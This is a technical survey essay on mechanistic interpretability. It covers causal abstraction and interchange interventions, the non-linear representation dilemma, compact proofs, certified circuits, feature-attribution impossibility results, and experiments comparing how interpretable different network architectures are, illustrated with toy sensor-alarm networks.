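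Suppose a model causes a disaster only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows this can multiply the probabilities and get 1 in 10¹⁸, while someone who only runs the model would need about 10¹⁸ tries to see one disaster.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) meets this standard for some random networks. Its method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates averages, variances and correlations for each layer in turn, without running the network. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it outperformed sampling over a wide range of computing budgets, and sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation. The center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* applies related methods to other random problems, including logic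 puzzles.

Random networks are the easy case, even though random weights have no short description, because "these weights are random" conveys everything important about them. A measure called *sophistication* captures this by counting only the bits needed to describe a set of which the weights are a typical member. Training creates unusual correlations that make the weights atypical of random ones, and the method fails on trained weights because it ignores these correlations. One proposed remedy is to find a more structured distribution from which the trained weights could plausibly have come. Parameter decomposition also looks for simpler structure in trained weights, but it aims for parts that people can study.

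The advantage over sampling grows with a network's width and shrinks with its depth. According to *ARC progress update*, recurrent networks should be much harder cases because they reuse the same weights at every step, which can produce interesting structure even when the weights are random. If so, looped transformers may be harder for the same reason.

Researchers still cannot fully explain most trained networks. The 432-weight network is one of the centre's open challenges, and *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, August 2026) describes networks with dozens to hundreds of weights as remarkably hard to interpret fully. Larger teams have turned to other goals. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports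 a similar shift at Anthropic, partly because investigating misbehaviour in current models had become urgent. The teams chose these goals for their current usefulness, so their decisions are weak evidence about whether full explanations exist.

Paul Christiano, who returned to lead the Alignment Research Center in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that he thinks good explanations of neural networks very likely exist. But he sees a less than even chance that finding them is not much harder than training the networks.

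## Checking that an explanation is true of the network

An explanation can describe a correct way to do a task without describing how a particular network does it, as the hand-built version of the 432-weight network showed. Claims that a design is interpretable depend on the explanations people have found in networks of that design, so they are poorly supported if nobody can tell true explanations from plausible ones.

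### Swapping a value between two runs

Here are two algorithms for the first alarm:

- *Pair first.* Work out P, which is true if sensors 1 and 2 are both on. Sound the alarm if P is true or if sensors 3 and 4 are both on.
- *Sensor first.* Note S, the reading of sensor 1. Sound the alarm if S and sensor 2 are both on or if sensors 3 and 4 are both on.

Both give the right answer for all 16 inputs, so comparing outputs can't show which of them describes the neuron h1. An *interchange intervention* can:

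1. Run the network on the input 1, 1, 0, 0 and record h1, which is 1.
2. Run it on 1, 0, 0, 0. Normally h1 would be 0 and the alarm would stay silent. Overwrite h1 with the recorded 1 and let the rest of the network run as usual.
3. Make the same swap in each algorithm, using P or S in place of h1, and compare the results.

| | Normal output for 1, 0, 0, 0 | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Network, swapping h1 | Silent | Alarm |
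| Pair first, swapping P | Silent | Alarm |
| Sensor first, swapping S | Silent | Silent |

The sensor-first algorithm fails because S was already 1, and sensor 2 is still off. Researchers repeat the test on many pairs of inputs and report how often the algorithm's output matches the network's, which is called the *interchange intervention accuracy*. Over all 256 ordered pairs, the pair-first algorithm scores 100%, but a wrong explanation can also score high. The sensor-first algorithm scores 81% because the difference between P and S doesn't affect the result of most swaps.

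*Causal abstraction* is the formal relation behind this test. In the version that *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) sets out, one sorts the network's variables into blocks, with a block for each variable in the algorithm and an optional block of leftovers. Each block needs a rule that translates its values into values of the algorithm's variable. For the alarm, the block for P contains only h1, and the rule translates 1 as "true" and 0 as "false". The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

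translation of (network after an intervention) = algorithm after the translated intervention

This definition can also cover values that no input produces, while swaps use only values from real runs. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) proves that an explanation passes every swap test exactly when the stricter relation holds on the states that swaps can reach.

In the mixed lamp network, a researcher has to swap the direction that carries h1, because swapping z1 would bring both signals across. *Distributed alignment search* looks for such directions by training. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of a Llama language model, describes the method as keeping the network's weights fixed while gradient descent adjusts a set of directions until swaps along them give the outputs that the algorithm predicts. This set of directions is an example of an *alignment map*. Training therefore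 pushes the map towards the result that is supposed to be evidence for the algorithm, and a flexible enough map might produce that result whatever the network does.

### When every algorithm fits

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this can happen. If the alignment map can be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that does the task, provided that:

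- the possible inputs form a countable set, as texts do;
- different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer;
- some setting of each layer's activations leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough parts, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps.

Roughly, the map can identify the input from a layer's activations, compute what the algorithm would do with it, and store the result in a new coordinate. After a swap, the map converts the coordinates back into activations. It can produce activations that make the network give the algorithm's answer, in which case the map itself has carried out the algorithm.

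The alarm network doesn't meet the second condition, because its hidden layer reduces 16 inputs to four combinations of h1 and h2. Transformers are more likely to meet it. Sutter and colleagues show that a transformer with random weights almost surely keeps all inputs distinct, if one ignores rounding.

They also trained maps of different kinds to see whether this matters in practice. In one task, a small network received four vectors and had to classify whether the first two and the last two were both matching pairs or both non-matching pairs. How well the expected algorithm fitted each layer depended on the kind of map. With linear maps, it fitted the early layers much better than the third, which seems to show where the network carries out the algorithm. With non-linear maps, it fitted all three layers almost perfectly, and it scored over 80% even on a network with random weights.

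Another task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The researchers used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only the two largest learned the task. A non-linear map aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size. These experiments go further than the theorem, which assumes a network that can do the task.

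### Many explanations of one small network

Even without such flexible maps, more than one explanation of a network may pass. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is parity for two inputs. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

One study found 85 circuits in a network that each computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. It then counted the ways to label each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, consistently with the neurons before it, and found about 536 per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total. The study also started from just two algorithms for XOR and found 159 places in the network where one or the other passed the swap test perfectly.

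Some of the labels depend on which values count as "on". A neuron that adds two binary inputs takes the values 0, 1 and 2. If "on" means at least 1, the neuron is an OR gate, and if it means 2, the neuron is an AND gate. Nothing in the neuron determines which threshold to use. Later neurons rule out some combinations of labels, but a great many remain.

The number of explanations depended on the architecture and on what the network had to learn. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of places where an algorithm fitted rose from 8 to 3,700. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced both numbers, though adding more than four gates made no clear difference.

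Two yes-or-no inputs give only four cases to get right, even with the noise the researchers added, so an explanation has few chances to fail. A language model does far more with each of its parts, and the results for several gates suggest that this leaves fewer explanations that fit. But the problem does not seem to be limited to XOR. The researchers also found 3,209 circuits that perfectly reproduced the last few layers of a network that tells handwritten zeros from ones.

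Méloux and colleagues consider whether having several explanations of a network is harmless. It is harmless when the explanations make the same predictions about anything one might do to the network. Physicists, for example, have two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions, and they use whichever is convenient. The 85 circuits, however, imply different answers about which neurons one could delete without affecting the output. Choosing the smallest circuit did not settle the matter either, and it would be odd to reject an entirely different explanation because it has one extra neuron.

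### Narrowing the field

Sutter and colleagues' proof no longer holds if the alignment map is restricted to linear functions. In their experiments, the scores of linear maps followed the language model's progress in learning the task fairly closely, as one would hope. The restriction may also miss little, since *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly. The known or suspected cases come from small recurrent networks that repeat sequences and from a model trained on the board game Othello, though researchers dispute the Othello case.

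This reply is partly circular. Researchers who look only for linear representations will find only linear ones, and their success won't show that the network has no others. Sutter and colleagues find the linear results more convincing but admit they can't justify this formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may have learned part of the task.

Another reply is to test the map on inputs unlike those used to train it. When Sutter and colleagues used different names in training and testing, the non-linear map for the sentence task failed. A map that has memorized names does not describe a general mechanism. Ordinary held-out examples are a weaker test, because the maps in Sutter and colleagues' main experiments passed it, even on untrained networks.

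In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two models work the same way without choosing a single explanation of how they work. For each model, they make variants by altering parts outside its circuit, which shouldn't change how it does the task. They then check whether a model's activations are closer to those of its own variants than to those of the other model. If the two models work the same way, the model's own variants should be closer only about half the time. The resulting score ranges from 0 (always distinguishable) to 1 (indistinguishable).

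To calibrate the score, they hand-wrote six transformers that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10, and made 100 variants of each. Four sort the numbers and two count them. Scores were high for models with the same algorithm, and averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the sentence task, scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between the two, which agrees with earlier findings that the families use different circuits.

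This could save a lot of work, because an explanation of a small model might carry over to a larger one. But somebody still has to check the explanation of the small model. The method also needs a circuit for each model before it can make variants, so there is still the problem that many circuits may fit.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

The tests described so far usually rely on samples, and a sample can miss rare failures. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses an explanation to prove that a network reaches at least a certain accuracy over all its inputs.

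The pair alarm with forty sensors shows how an explanation shortens a proof. Testing the network on every input would take about a trillion runs. Someone who knows that each of the twenty neurons reads a single pair can prove that the network is 100% accurate by checking four combinations for each neuron, 80 in all, and confirming that any active neuron sets off the alarm.

The proof assumes the worst-case values for any part of the network that the explanation leaves out. The guarantee is therefore true even if the explanation is wrong, but either it will be weak, such as "at least 3% accurate", or the proof will take as long as trying every input.

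Gross and colleagues tested this on one-layer transformers that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and report the largest. The models have a single attention head and no MLP. The explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4, so 60 gets about 3.4 times as much as 59. The researchers trained 151 of these models from different starting weights and applied 102 proof strategies to each. These are four of them:

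| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Try all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Treat the model as a sum of separate paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of attention | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding two effects | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof is shorter because, in this architecture, a model that is right about certain sequences with at most three different numbers must also be right about mixtures of them. The last two rows differ in how they handle two effects that depend on the same number. The cruder proof takes the worst case of each effect separately, as if that number could have two values at once. The researchers knew that one effect depended mostly on the shared number, so they moved most of it into the calculation of the other. Knowing this doubled the guarantee without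 making the proof longer.

Judging an explanation requires looking at both the strength of its guarantee and the length of its proof. Trying every input gives the strongest guarantee but explains nothing. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the strength of the guarantee as a measure of accuracy and the shortness of the proof as a measure of simplicity. Together, these measures can rank explanations that would otherwise be hard to choose between. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied both measures to networks that learn operations such as combining two rearrangements of five objects. Its explanation gave stronger guarantees with shorter proofs than earlier explanations of the same kind of network.

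### Why small errors add up

The short proofs lost a lot, even though the models' accuracy was nearly perfect and the explanation of attention was close to exact. The main pattern in the table of attention scores was about 620 times as strong as the next.

Suppose each neuron in the forty-sensor alarm also has a stray weight of 0.01 or −0.01, chosen at random, from each of the 38 sensors outside its pair. The network adds the twenty neurons' outputs and sounds the alarm if the total exceeds 0.5. On a typical input that should leave the alarm silent, the stray weights mostly cancel, and the total is about 0.2. The network almost always gets such inputs right.

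If a proof uses only the size of the stray weights, we can't assume that they cancel. Up to 20 sensors can be on, one from each pair, without any pair being complete. The 19 sensors outside a neuron's own pair could then add 0.19 to it, and the twenty neurons could total 3.8, far above 0.5. The proof can't rule out a false alarm on such an input, even though one may never happen. Checking how the signs of the weights combine would give a better answer, but examining the weights in that detail makes the proof longer.

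In the transformers, the table of attention scores is the product of several matrices. When Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately and assumed the worst combination of errors, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large, which made the guarantee trivial. They suspect that there is often no short reason why such errors cancel. If so, a proof may fail even when the explanation is as good as it can be, so a weak guarantee is not strong evidence against an explanation. They suggest estimating typical errors instead, an approach the Alignment Research Center has since developed.

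MLPs make the proofs harder because of their thresholds. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies an MLP that helps add numbers on a clock, and explains the layer as approximating an integral, the area under a curve. The aim is a proof that reads each weight about once. A proof that used no understanding of the layer would go through all the weights for every input. With 65,000 weights and 10,000 inputs, the shorter proof would take about 75,000 steps instead of 650 million.

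### Circuits that come with guarantees

Two methods from February 2026 attach guarantees to circuits, but the guarantees cover different things.

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan guarantee that a circuit agrees with its network on every input in a region, not only on the examples used to find it. The region contains all images that differ from a given image by at most a small amount at each pixel. They join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that, for every image in the region, the circuit's and the network's scores for the correct class differ by no more than a set amount. The researchers remove parts of the circuit one at a time and keep each removal only if the proof still succeeds.

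They compared the results with circuits tested only on a few sample images:

| Task | Parts in the network | Size of ordinary circuit | Ordinary circuits that hold over the region | Size of guaranteed circuit | Time to find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
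| Guiding an aircraft on a runway | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Adding one to three parts usually turned a fragile circuit into a guaranteed one. However, the share of circuits that pass depends on what counts as agreement with the network. For handwritten digits, 73% of ordinary circuits passed when they only had to preserve half of the winning class's lead over the runner-up. The guarantees also cover only small regions. When the region for digits was five times as wide, the guaranteed circuit grew to about 29 of the 31 neurons, which is hardly simpler than the network.

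A related guarantee covers the parts outside the circuit. These parts can take any values that inputs in the region would give them, rather than being fixed at zero or at their average. Between 33% and 63% of ordinary circuits passed this test.

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) provides a guarantee about the search for a circuit, which often gives a different result when researchers swap a few of the examples that define a behaviour, such as one photograph of a crocodile for another. The method runs the search 1,000 times, and each example has a 60% chance of being deleted in each run. A part belongs to the certified circuit if the evidence shows that the search would include it more than 95% of the time.

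If someone changes one example, the search deletes that example in 60% of runs, and those runs come out as they would have before. At most 40% of the votes can change, so a part that had 95% of the votes keeps at least 55%, still a majority. With two changes, only 36% of runs delete both examples, and the majority is no longer guaranteed. At these settings, the guarantee covers a single change, with 99.9% confidence. Larger sets of examples allow guarantees covering up to 59 changes.

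This method treats the search as a black box, so it works on much larger models, including the image classifier ResNet-101 and GPT-2 Small. It takes only about 2.4 times as long as one ordinary search. In GPT-2 Small, the certified circuits for three tasks had 38% to 75% fewer connections than ordinary ones and were just as accurate on the usual kind of prompt.

A stable circuit can still explain a network poorly, and the image results suggest that some of the certified circuits do. On a set of unusually difficult photographs, ResNet-101 classified 7% correctly, while its certified circuits classified 94% correctly. A circuit that faithfully explains the network should make the same mistakes, though Anani and colleagues take the higher accuracy as a sign that the circuits capture the concept better. They also tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that labelled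 every image "crocodile" would have scored 100% on crocodiles.

### Designs that are cheaper to check

A swap test is simplest when the algorithm's variables correspond to individual neurons. Researchers then don't need to train an alignment map, which could compute the algorithm itself and make the network appear to implement it. Sutter and colleagues found that swapping individual neurons generally gave the worst fit in their dense networks. Designs that encourage one feature per neuron, such as weight-sparse transformers and TopK layers, should do better on this test because researchers can swap a single neuron directly.

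Sparse designs use extra width to keep features apart, but in the dense networks Méloux and colleagues tested, extra width greatly increased the number of explanations that fitted. Sparsity should reduce that number, since a circuit can't use a connection that doesn't exist. The experiments don't show whether width or sparsity would have the larger effect in a wide, sparse network.

Whether Hadad and colleagues' verifier can give an exact answer depends on the activation function. It can in principle do so for a ReLU network, because the network is made up of flat pieces, but the problem is NP-hard and the researchers had to stop some queries after 45 seconds. The attention in a standard transformer is curved, so the verifier can compute only approximate bounds. Certifying the search for a circuit takes about as much computation for any design because it treats the model as a black box.

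Compact proofs gain the most from a suitable architecture. Gross and colleagues' 95% guarantee relied on the separate paths of a one-layer transformer without MLPs. Sparse weights should also help with the errors. In the forty-sensor alarm, the worst case came entirely from 760 stray weights of 0.01, which would contribute nothing if they were exactly zero. The varying scale of layer normalisation would still be an obstacle in a sparse model.

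## Testing whether the architecture made the difference

Sparse language models seem easier to explain than dense ones, but the models people compare often also differ in width, accuracy or how researchers examined them. To show that sparsity itself is the reason, researchers can define interpretability precisely and prove that sparsity improves it. Or they can change the sparsity, keep everything else as similar as possible, and measure how interpretability changes.

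### Deriving the claim from a definition

Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*, draw a model as a *string diagram*. Its wires stand for variables, and its boxes for the processes that turn some variables into others. One of their examples has four boxes and predicts how slippery the ground outside a house will be:

season → sprinkler

season → rainfall

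sprinkler and rainfall → wetness

wetness → slipperiness

An interpretation gives the wires and boxes names, such as "sprinkler". It can also give their values meanings, such as "off" for 0 and "on" for 1. Tull and colleagues call a model *compositionally interpretable* if every wire and box has a name that people understand.

We can then explain some of the model's behavior from the diagram alone, without knowing what calculation each box performs. The season affects slipperiness only through wetness, so if we hold wetness at zero, changing the season can't change the model's prediction. In a fully connected network, every input has a path to every output, so we can't make this kind of argument from its diagram. Missing connections can therefore make a model easier to interpret, because they can rule out an influence whatever the remaining weights are.

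The names have to come from somewhere else, though. Tull and colleagues point out that the same kind of model can be interpretable in one setting but not another. If "wetness" were a neuron that nobody could name, the model would fail their definition with the same wiring. One part like that rules out even a tiny network. They treat size as a separate matter, so a decision tree with a million meaningful tests passes, though it may be too large for anyone to follow.

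Under Barbiero and colleagues' 2025 definition, a model is interpretable to someone if that person can predict its answers in their own terms. Given a translated input, the person must always work out the same answer that we get by running the model and translating its output. *Neural Interpretable Reasoning* (2025) describes this as getting the same result whether we translate before or after querying.

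The slippery-ground model has only four possible inputs, so anyone could pass this test by memorizing its predictions. They could do the same for a tangled network with no nameable parts that made the same four predictions, although that network would fail Tull and colleagues' definition.

With more inputs, the difficulty is checking that the two routes always agree. Barbiero and colleagues prove that the check can be shorter than a full list of inputs if a smaller set of concepts preserves everything relevant to the answer, and if each concept translates correctly. Here is what this means for the alarm with forty sensors in twenty pairs:

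| What the person reasons about | Cases to check |
|---|---|
| All forty sensors together | about 1.1 trillion |
| Twenty concepts, each "both sensors in this pair are on" | about 1 million |
| The same concepts, combined two at a time | 76 |

The last row has 19 steps with four cases each. Sparsity and modularity follow from the definition as ways to shorten the check, though they are not part of it. The second and third rows leave out confirming that the network computes the twenty concepts. That takes only 80 more cases here, because each pair has its own neuron, but it could be the hardest part of the check for a network that has to recognize "red" or "even" in a photograph. The definition doesn't exclude any architecture, since Barbiero and colleagues accept that every function is interpretable in principle to somebody.

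In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero and several co-authors revised the definition. They now consider correct prediction necessary but not sufficient, and add three requirements. The model should keep only the information its task needs, its concepts should mean what they mean to the user, and its calculations should be of a kind the user can reason about. In their example of the last requirement, a student who can reason only with weighted sums can't simulate a model that computes XOR, but a researcher who can also use a threshold can.

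These requirements rule out decision trees that test individual pixels, because a pixel is not a concept. They also rule out models that predict readable concepts and then feed them into an ordinary deep network. But they would allow too many models if they set no limit on the number of thresholds, because every ReLU network is a combination of weighted sums and thresholds. The limit should depend on how many thresholds a person can handle, which only experiments on people can determine.

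Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, object that such requirements are hard to apply to existing black-box models. They build on Tull and colleagues' diagrams and measure description length instead. Splitting a model into simpler parts shortens the description of each part, but adds wiring and may introduce unfamiliar concepts. They prove that a split which shortens the model's description gives a more concise explanation, by their measure, exactly when

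bits saved on the parts and wiring ≥ extra bits needed to interpret the parts

A split that saves 400 bits is an improvement if its parts take 300 more bits to interpret, but not if they take 500 more. Researchers can calculate the savings from the model, but the added interpretation bits depend on the reader. Gauderis and colleagues show that compression always helps if shorter descriptions are also easier for people to interpret. But researchers testing whether sparsity helps can't assume that shorter descriptions are easier to interpret, because that is most of what they are trying to find out.

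### A limit that depends on the kind of model

Some limits on explanation apply only to certain classes of model. *Feature attribution* methods score each input for its contribution to a decision. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a sufficiently rich class of models, common scores can be no better than guessing at some questions, such as whether raising an applicant's credit score would raise or lower their chance of getting a loan.

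The theorem covers methods with two properties. *Completeness* means the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline (a reference set of inputs). *Linearity* means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's score depends only on its own function. Two of the most popular methods, SHAP and integrated gradients, have both.

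Two models with a single input show the problem:

A(x) = x

B(x) = 3 relu(x) − 4 relu(x − 0.5)

| x | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

If the baseline is x = 0, any complete method gives x = 1 a score of 1 in both models. But increasing x slightly from 1 raises A's output and lowers B's, so we can't use the score to predict which will happen.

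For the general theorem, the input must be able to vary continuously around the example, and the baseline must include values outside the range we are asking about. The class of models must also be rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the example with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Any test that uses only the score then satisfies

rate of correct "yes" answers + rate of correct "no" answers ≤ 1

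where each rate is for the worst model in the class. Tossing a coin achieves ½ + ½. Reasonably large ReLU networks are a rich enough class.

In a linear model, dividing an input's score by the input's distance from the baseline gives the slope. If a model has one input and we know it can only rise or only fall, the sign of the score shows the direction. Scores can still mislead for other simple models. Bilodeau and colleagues also studied the functions axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution. This class is too small for the main theorem to apply, but for some baselines the score still has the wrong sign for between a quarter and half of the functions.

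Sparsity doesn't solve the problem either, because model B needs only two neurons. But anyone who can see B's weights can work out that its output falls after 0.5. The theorem applies to people who see only the scores, so it shows a limit of the tool and doesn't show that the models themselves are uninterpretable. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times near the input in question, which answers the loan question directly.

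The failures also occurred in trained networks. Across ten networks trained on each of eight datasets, SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing. Simpler methods, such as measuring the output's rate of change at the input, sometimes did better on tables of data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scoring inputs separately can fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, while scoring inputs in groups can succeed. In the pair alarm, a joint score for sensors 1 and 2 is more natural than dividing the credit between them. A network that groups its inputs could therefore look more interpretable partly because its scores are for groups, so a fair comparison would also allow grouped scores for ordinary networks.

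### Nine vision models and one test

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) is the largest human-subject study comparing architectures. It tested nine image classifiers, ranging in size from GoogLeNet (6.8 million parameters) to ConvNeXt-B (89 million). The models also differed in width, depth, type of layer, amount of training data, and resistance to images altered to fool them.

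The researchers chose 84 units at random from each model. For each unit, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly. They then chose which of two new images activated the unit more, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Thirty people judged each unit.

When the reference images were real photographs, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for every model. Few of the differences between models were statistically significant, and the newest designs scored slightly lower than GoogLeNet, the oldest. Pretraining on 400 million images instead of 1 million made no practical difference to the average score. People did worse with artificial images designed to activate each unit, and those scores tended to fall as the models' accuracy rose.

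This is strong evidence that larger and newer models don't automatically have clearer units. It is weaker evidence that architecture makes no difference, because the test was easy. One of the two new images was among those that activated the unit most in the whole dataset, and the other was among those that activated it least. A neuron that responds to both cats and cars might pass this test if its strongest activations were all for cats. Zimmermann and colleagues made the test harder for two models by choosing less extreme images. Accuracy fell sharply, and with artificial reference images it was close to chance. Units that did well on the easy test did not necessarily do well on the harder one, so the nine models might have ranked differently on the harder test.

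The test also assumes that features line up with individual units. A network with clean features along rotated directions would do badly on it, even if those directions were easy to find.

Bau and colleagues ranked ResNet above GoogLeNet, which seemed to favour newer designs. But they counted concepts, which gave wider layers an advantage. Zimmermann and colleagues instead averaged over units, so both results could be correct.

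Zimmermann and colleagues also checked whether units that were active for fewer images were easier to interpret, and found no meaningful relationship. This is compatible with the later success of TopK layers, which let only a few neurons fire. A unit in an ordinary network may be active for few images and still respond to several unrelated things, and nothing in its training pushed it to specialize.

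### What else could explain a difference

The experiment with TopK layers by Korznikov and colleagues is a much better controlled comparison, though a language model judged the neurons instead of people. They trained all their models on the same data, in the same order and with the same random seed, and varied only width and sparsity. The main sparse model scored well above both a dense model of equal width and a narrower dense model with similar loss.

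Both comparisons were necessary because a constraint usually makes a model less accurate, so researchers who add one can't keep both size and loss the same. If a sparse model has clearer neurons than the dense model of equal width but not the narrower model, it might be because the sparse model has learned less. If it has clearer neurons than only the narrower model, the extra neurons might be responsible.

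The 95% confidence interval for the sparse model's score, 0.82 to 0.91, reflects only the uncertainty from which 100 neurons the researchers sampled. They trained each design only once, so we can't tell how much the score would change with another seed.

These are the main alternative explanations that a comparison has to deal with:

| What differs besides the design | How it could mislead | Possible remedy |
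|---|---|---|
| Performance | A less able model may have less to explain | Compare models with equal loss |
| Size | Extra neurons leave more room for separate features | Add a comparison at equal size |
| Training data | Some datasets contain more familiar concepts | Use the same data in the same order |
| The tool | Researchers may have tuned it for one design | Spend the same effort tuning it for each |
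| The judge | Some features are easy to name but unimportant | Test whether people can predict the model's behaviour |
| Luck | One training run may turn out unusually well | Train each design from several seeds |

Two models with the same average loss can have different abilities. One might be better at grammar and the other at remembering names. So researchers should also check that the models do equally well on the behaviour they want to explain.

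The tool is a particular problem for images because researchers developed the methods for making artificial reference images mostly on GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues had to automate some of the settings to treat other models fairly, and they chose not to use an existing method for vision transformers because one of its steps seemed hard to justify.

A measure that works the same way for every design would help. Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, calculate how strongly a neuron's activations support a statement such as "this image shows a 3". They apply the same formula to image classifiers, networks for tabular data and language models. But the formula depends on the size of the activations, so rescaling a neuron's weights can change its result even when the network's outputs stay the same, as with the n-cut. Researchers would have to put the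 activations on a common scale before comparing architectures, and would still need to test whether people understood the results.

### An experiment that would separate the theories

Researchers could start with a small transformer trained on simple stories and make one architectural change at a time. They could train each design with several numbers of residual channels, then compare models with equal loss. Stopping some models early to equalize the loss would be a mistake, because Gao and colleagues found that longer training generally made circuits larger.

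To test *sparsity*, they would reduce the share of nonzero weights and let training choose which ones to keep. To test *modularity*, they would keep the number of weights the same and change only where they can go. Suppose two neighbouring layers have 200 neurons each, divided into two groups of 100. There are 40,000 possible connections, and each network may use 2,000:

| | Connections within groups | Connections between groups | Average inputs per neuron |
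|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped | 1,900 | 100 | 10 |
| Scattered at random | about 1,000 | about 1,000 | 10 |

The two networks are equally sparse, so any consistent difference in how well people understand them would come from how their connections are arranged. In most experiments on modularity so far, the more modular networks also had fewer or weaker connections, so those experiments can't separate the effects of the two properties.

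To test *depth*, researchers could divide a total of 8,192 MLP neurons and 32 attention heads among 4, 8 or 16 layers, keeping the number of connections per neuron the same. Deeper networks would then have narrower layers, so researchers could check whether the narrowing mattered with an extra set of models that add layers without changing width.

Participants would get the same amount of time and the same tools for each network, without knowing its design. They would then predict its outputs on inputs they had not seen, including inputs with one detail changed. Researchers would also measure circuit sizes and how accurately people could describe individual neurons. The theories predict different patterns:

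| Change, at equal loss | One prediction | A different prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Wider dense layers | If neurons share features by accident, far fewer will be polysemantic | If neurons are scarce, the network will store more features and sharing will continue |
| Fewer nonzero weights, with plenty of neurons | If weights discourage sharing when they are scarce, neurons will be clearer and circuits smaller | Worst-case complexity theory gives no reason to expect a change |
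| Grouped connections instead of scattered ones | If modules matter, people will need to study fewer parts to predict the effect of a change | If only the number of connections matters, there will be no difference |
| More layers, same number of neurons | If small steps help, individual neurons will be easier to explain | If unfamiliar intermediate results are the main obstacle, whole decisions will take longer to follow |

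Both predictions about depth could be correct, so the experiment needs to measure understanding of single neurons and understanding of whole decisions separately.

There is already a little evidence on the first row. When Korznikov and colleagues made their dense layers 32 times as wide, the interpretability score rose only from 0.565 to 0.667. This fits a scarcity of neurons better than accidental sharing, but the models had different losses. The accidental theory's prediction also applies only to networks with enough neurons for every feature, and nobody knows how many features these models would use.

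Changing one property at a time can miss effects that appear only when two properties change together. Sparse weights may separate features only when the network has spare neurons, which could be why pruning didn't shrink the circuits in Zhang's image classifiers. To test this, researchers would need to compare all four combinations of sparse or dense weights and wide or narrow networks.

Researchers should also run every tool on untrained networks, as Sutter and colleagues did, and on nonsense tasks, as Drori did. If a tool finds equally good explanations in these cases, its results are weak evidence about the trained model.

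Testing how well people can interpret individual neurons would be affordable. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that judging all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take over 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. At that rate, testing 84 neurons in each of 40 small models (eight designs, each trained five times), with 30 people per neuron, would cost about $13,000. Asking people to predict a whole model's behaviour would cost more, because they would first need time to study its circuits.
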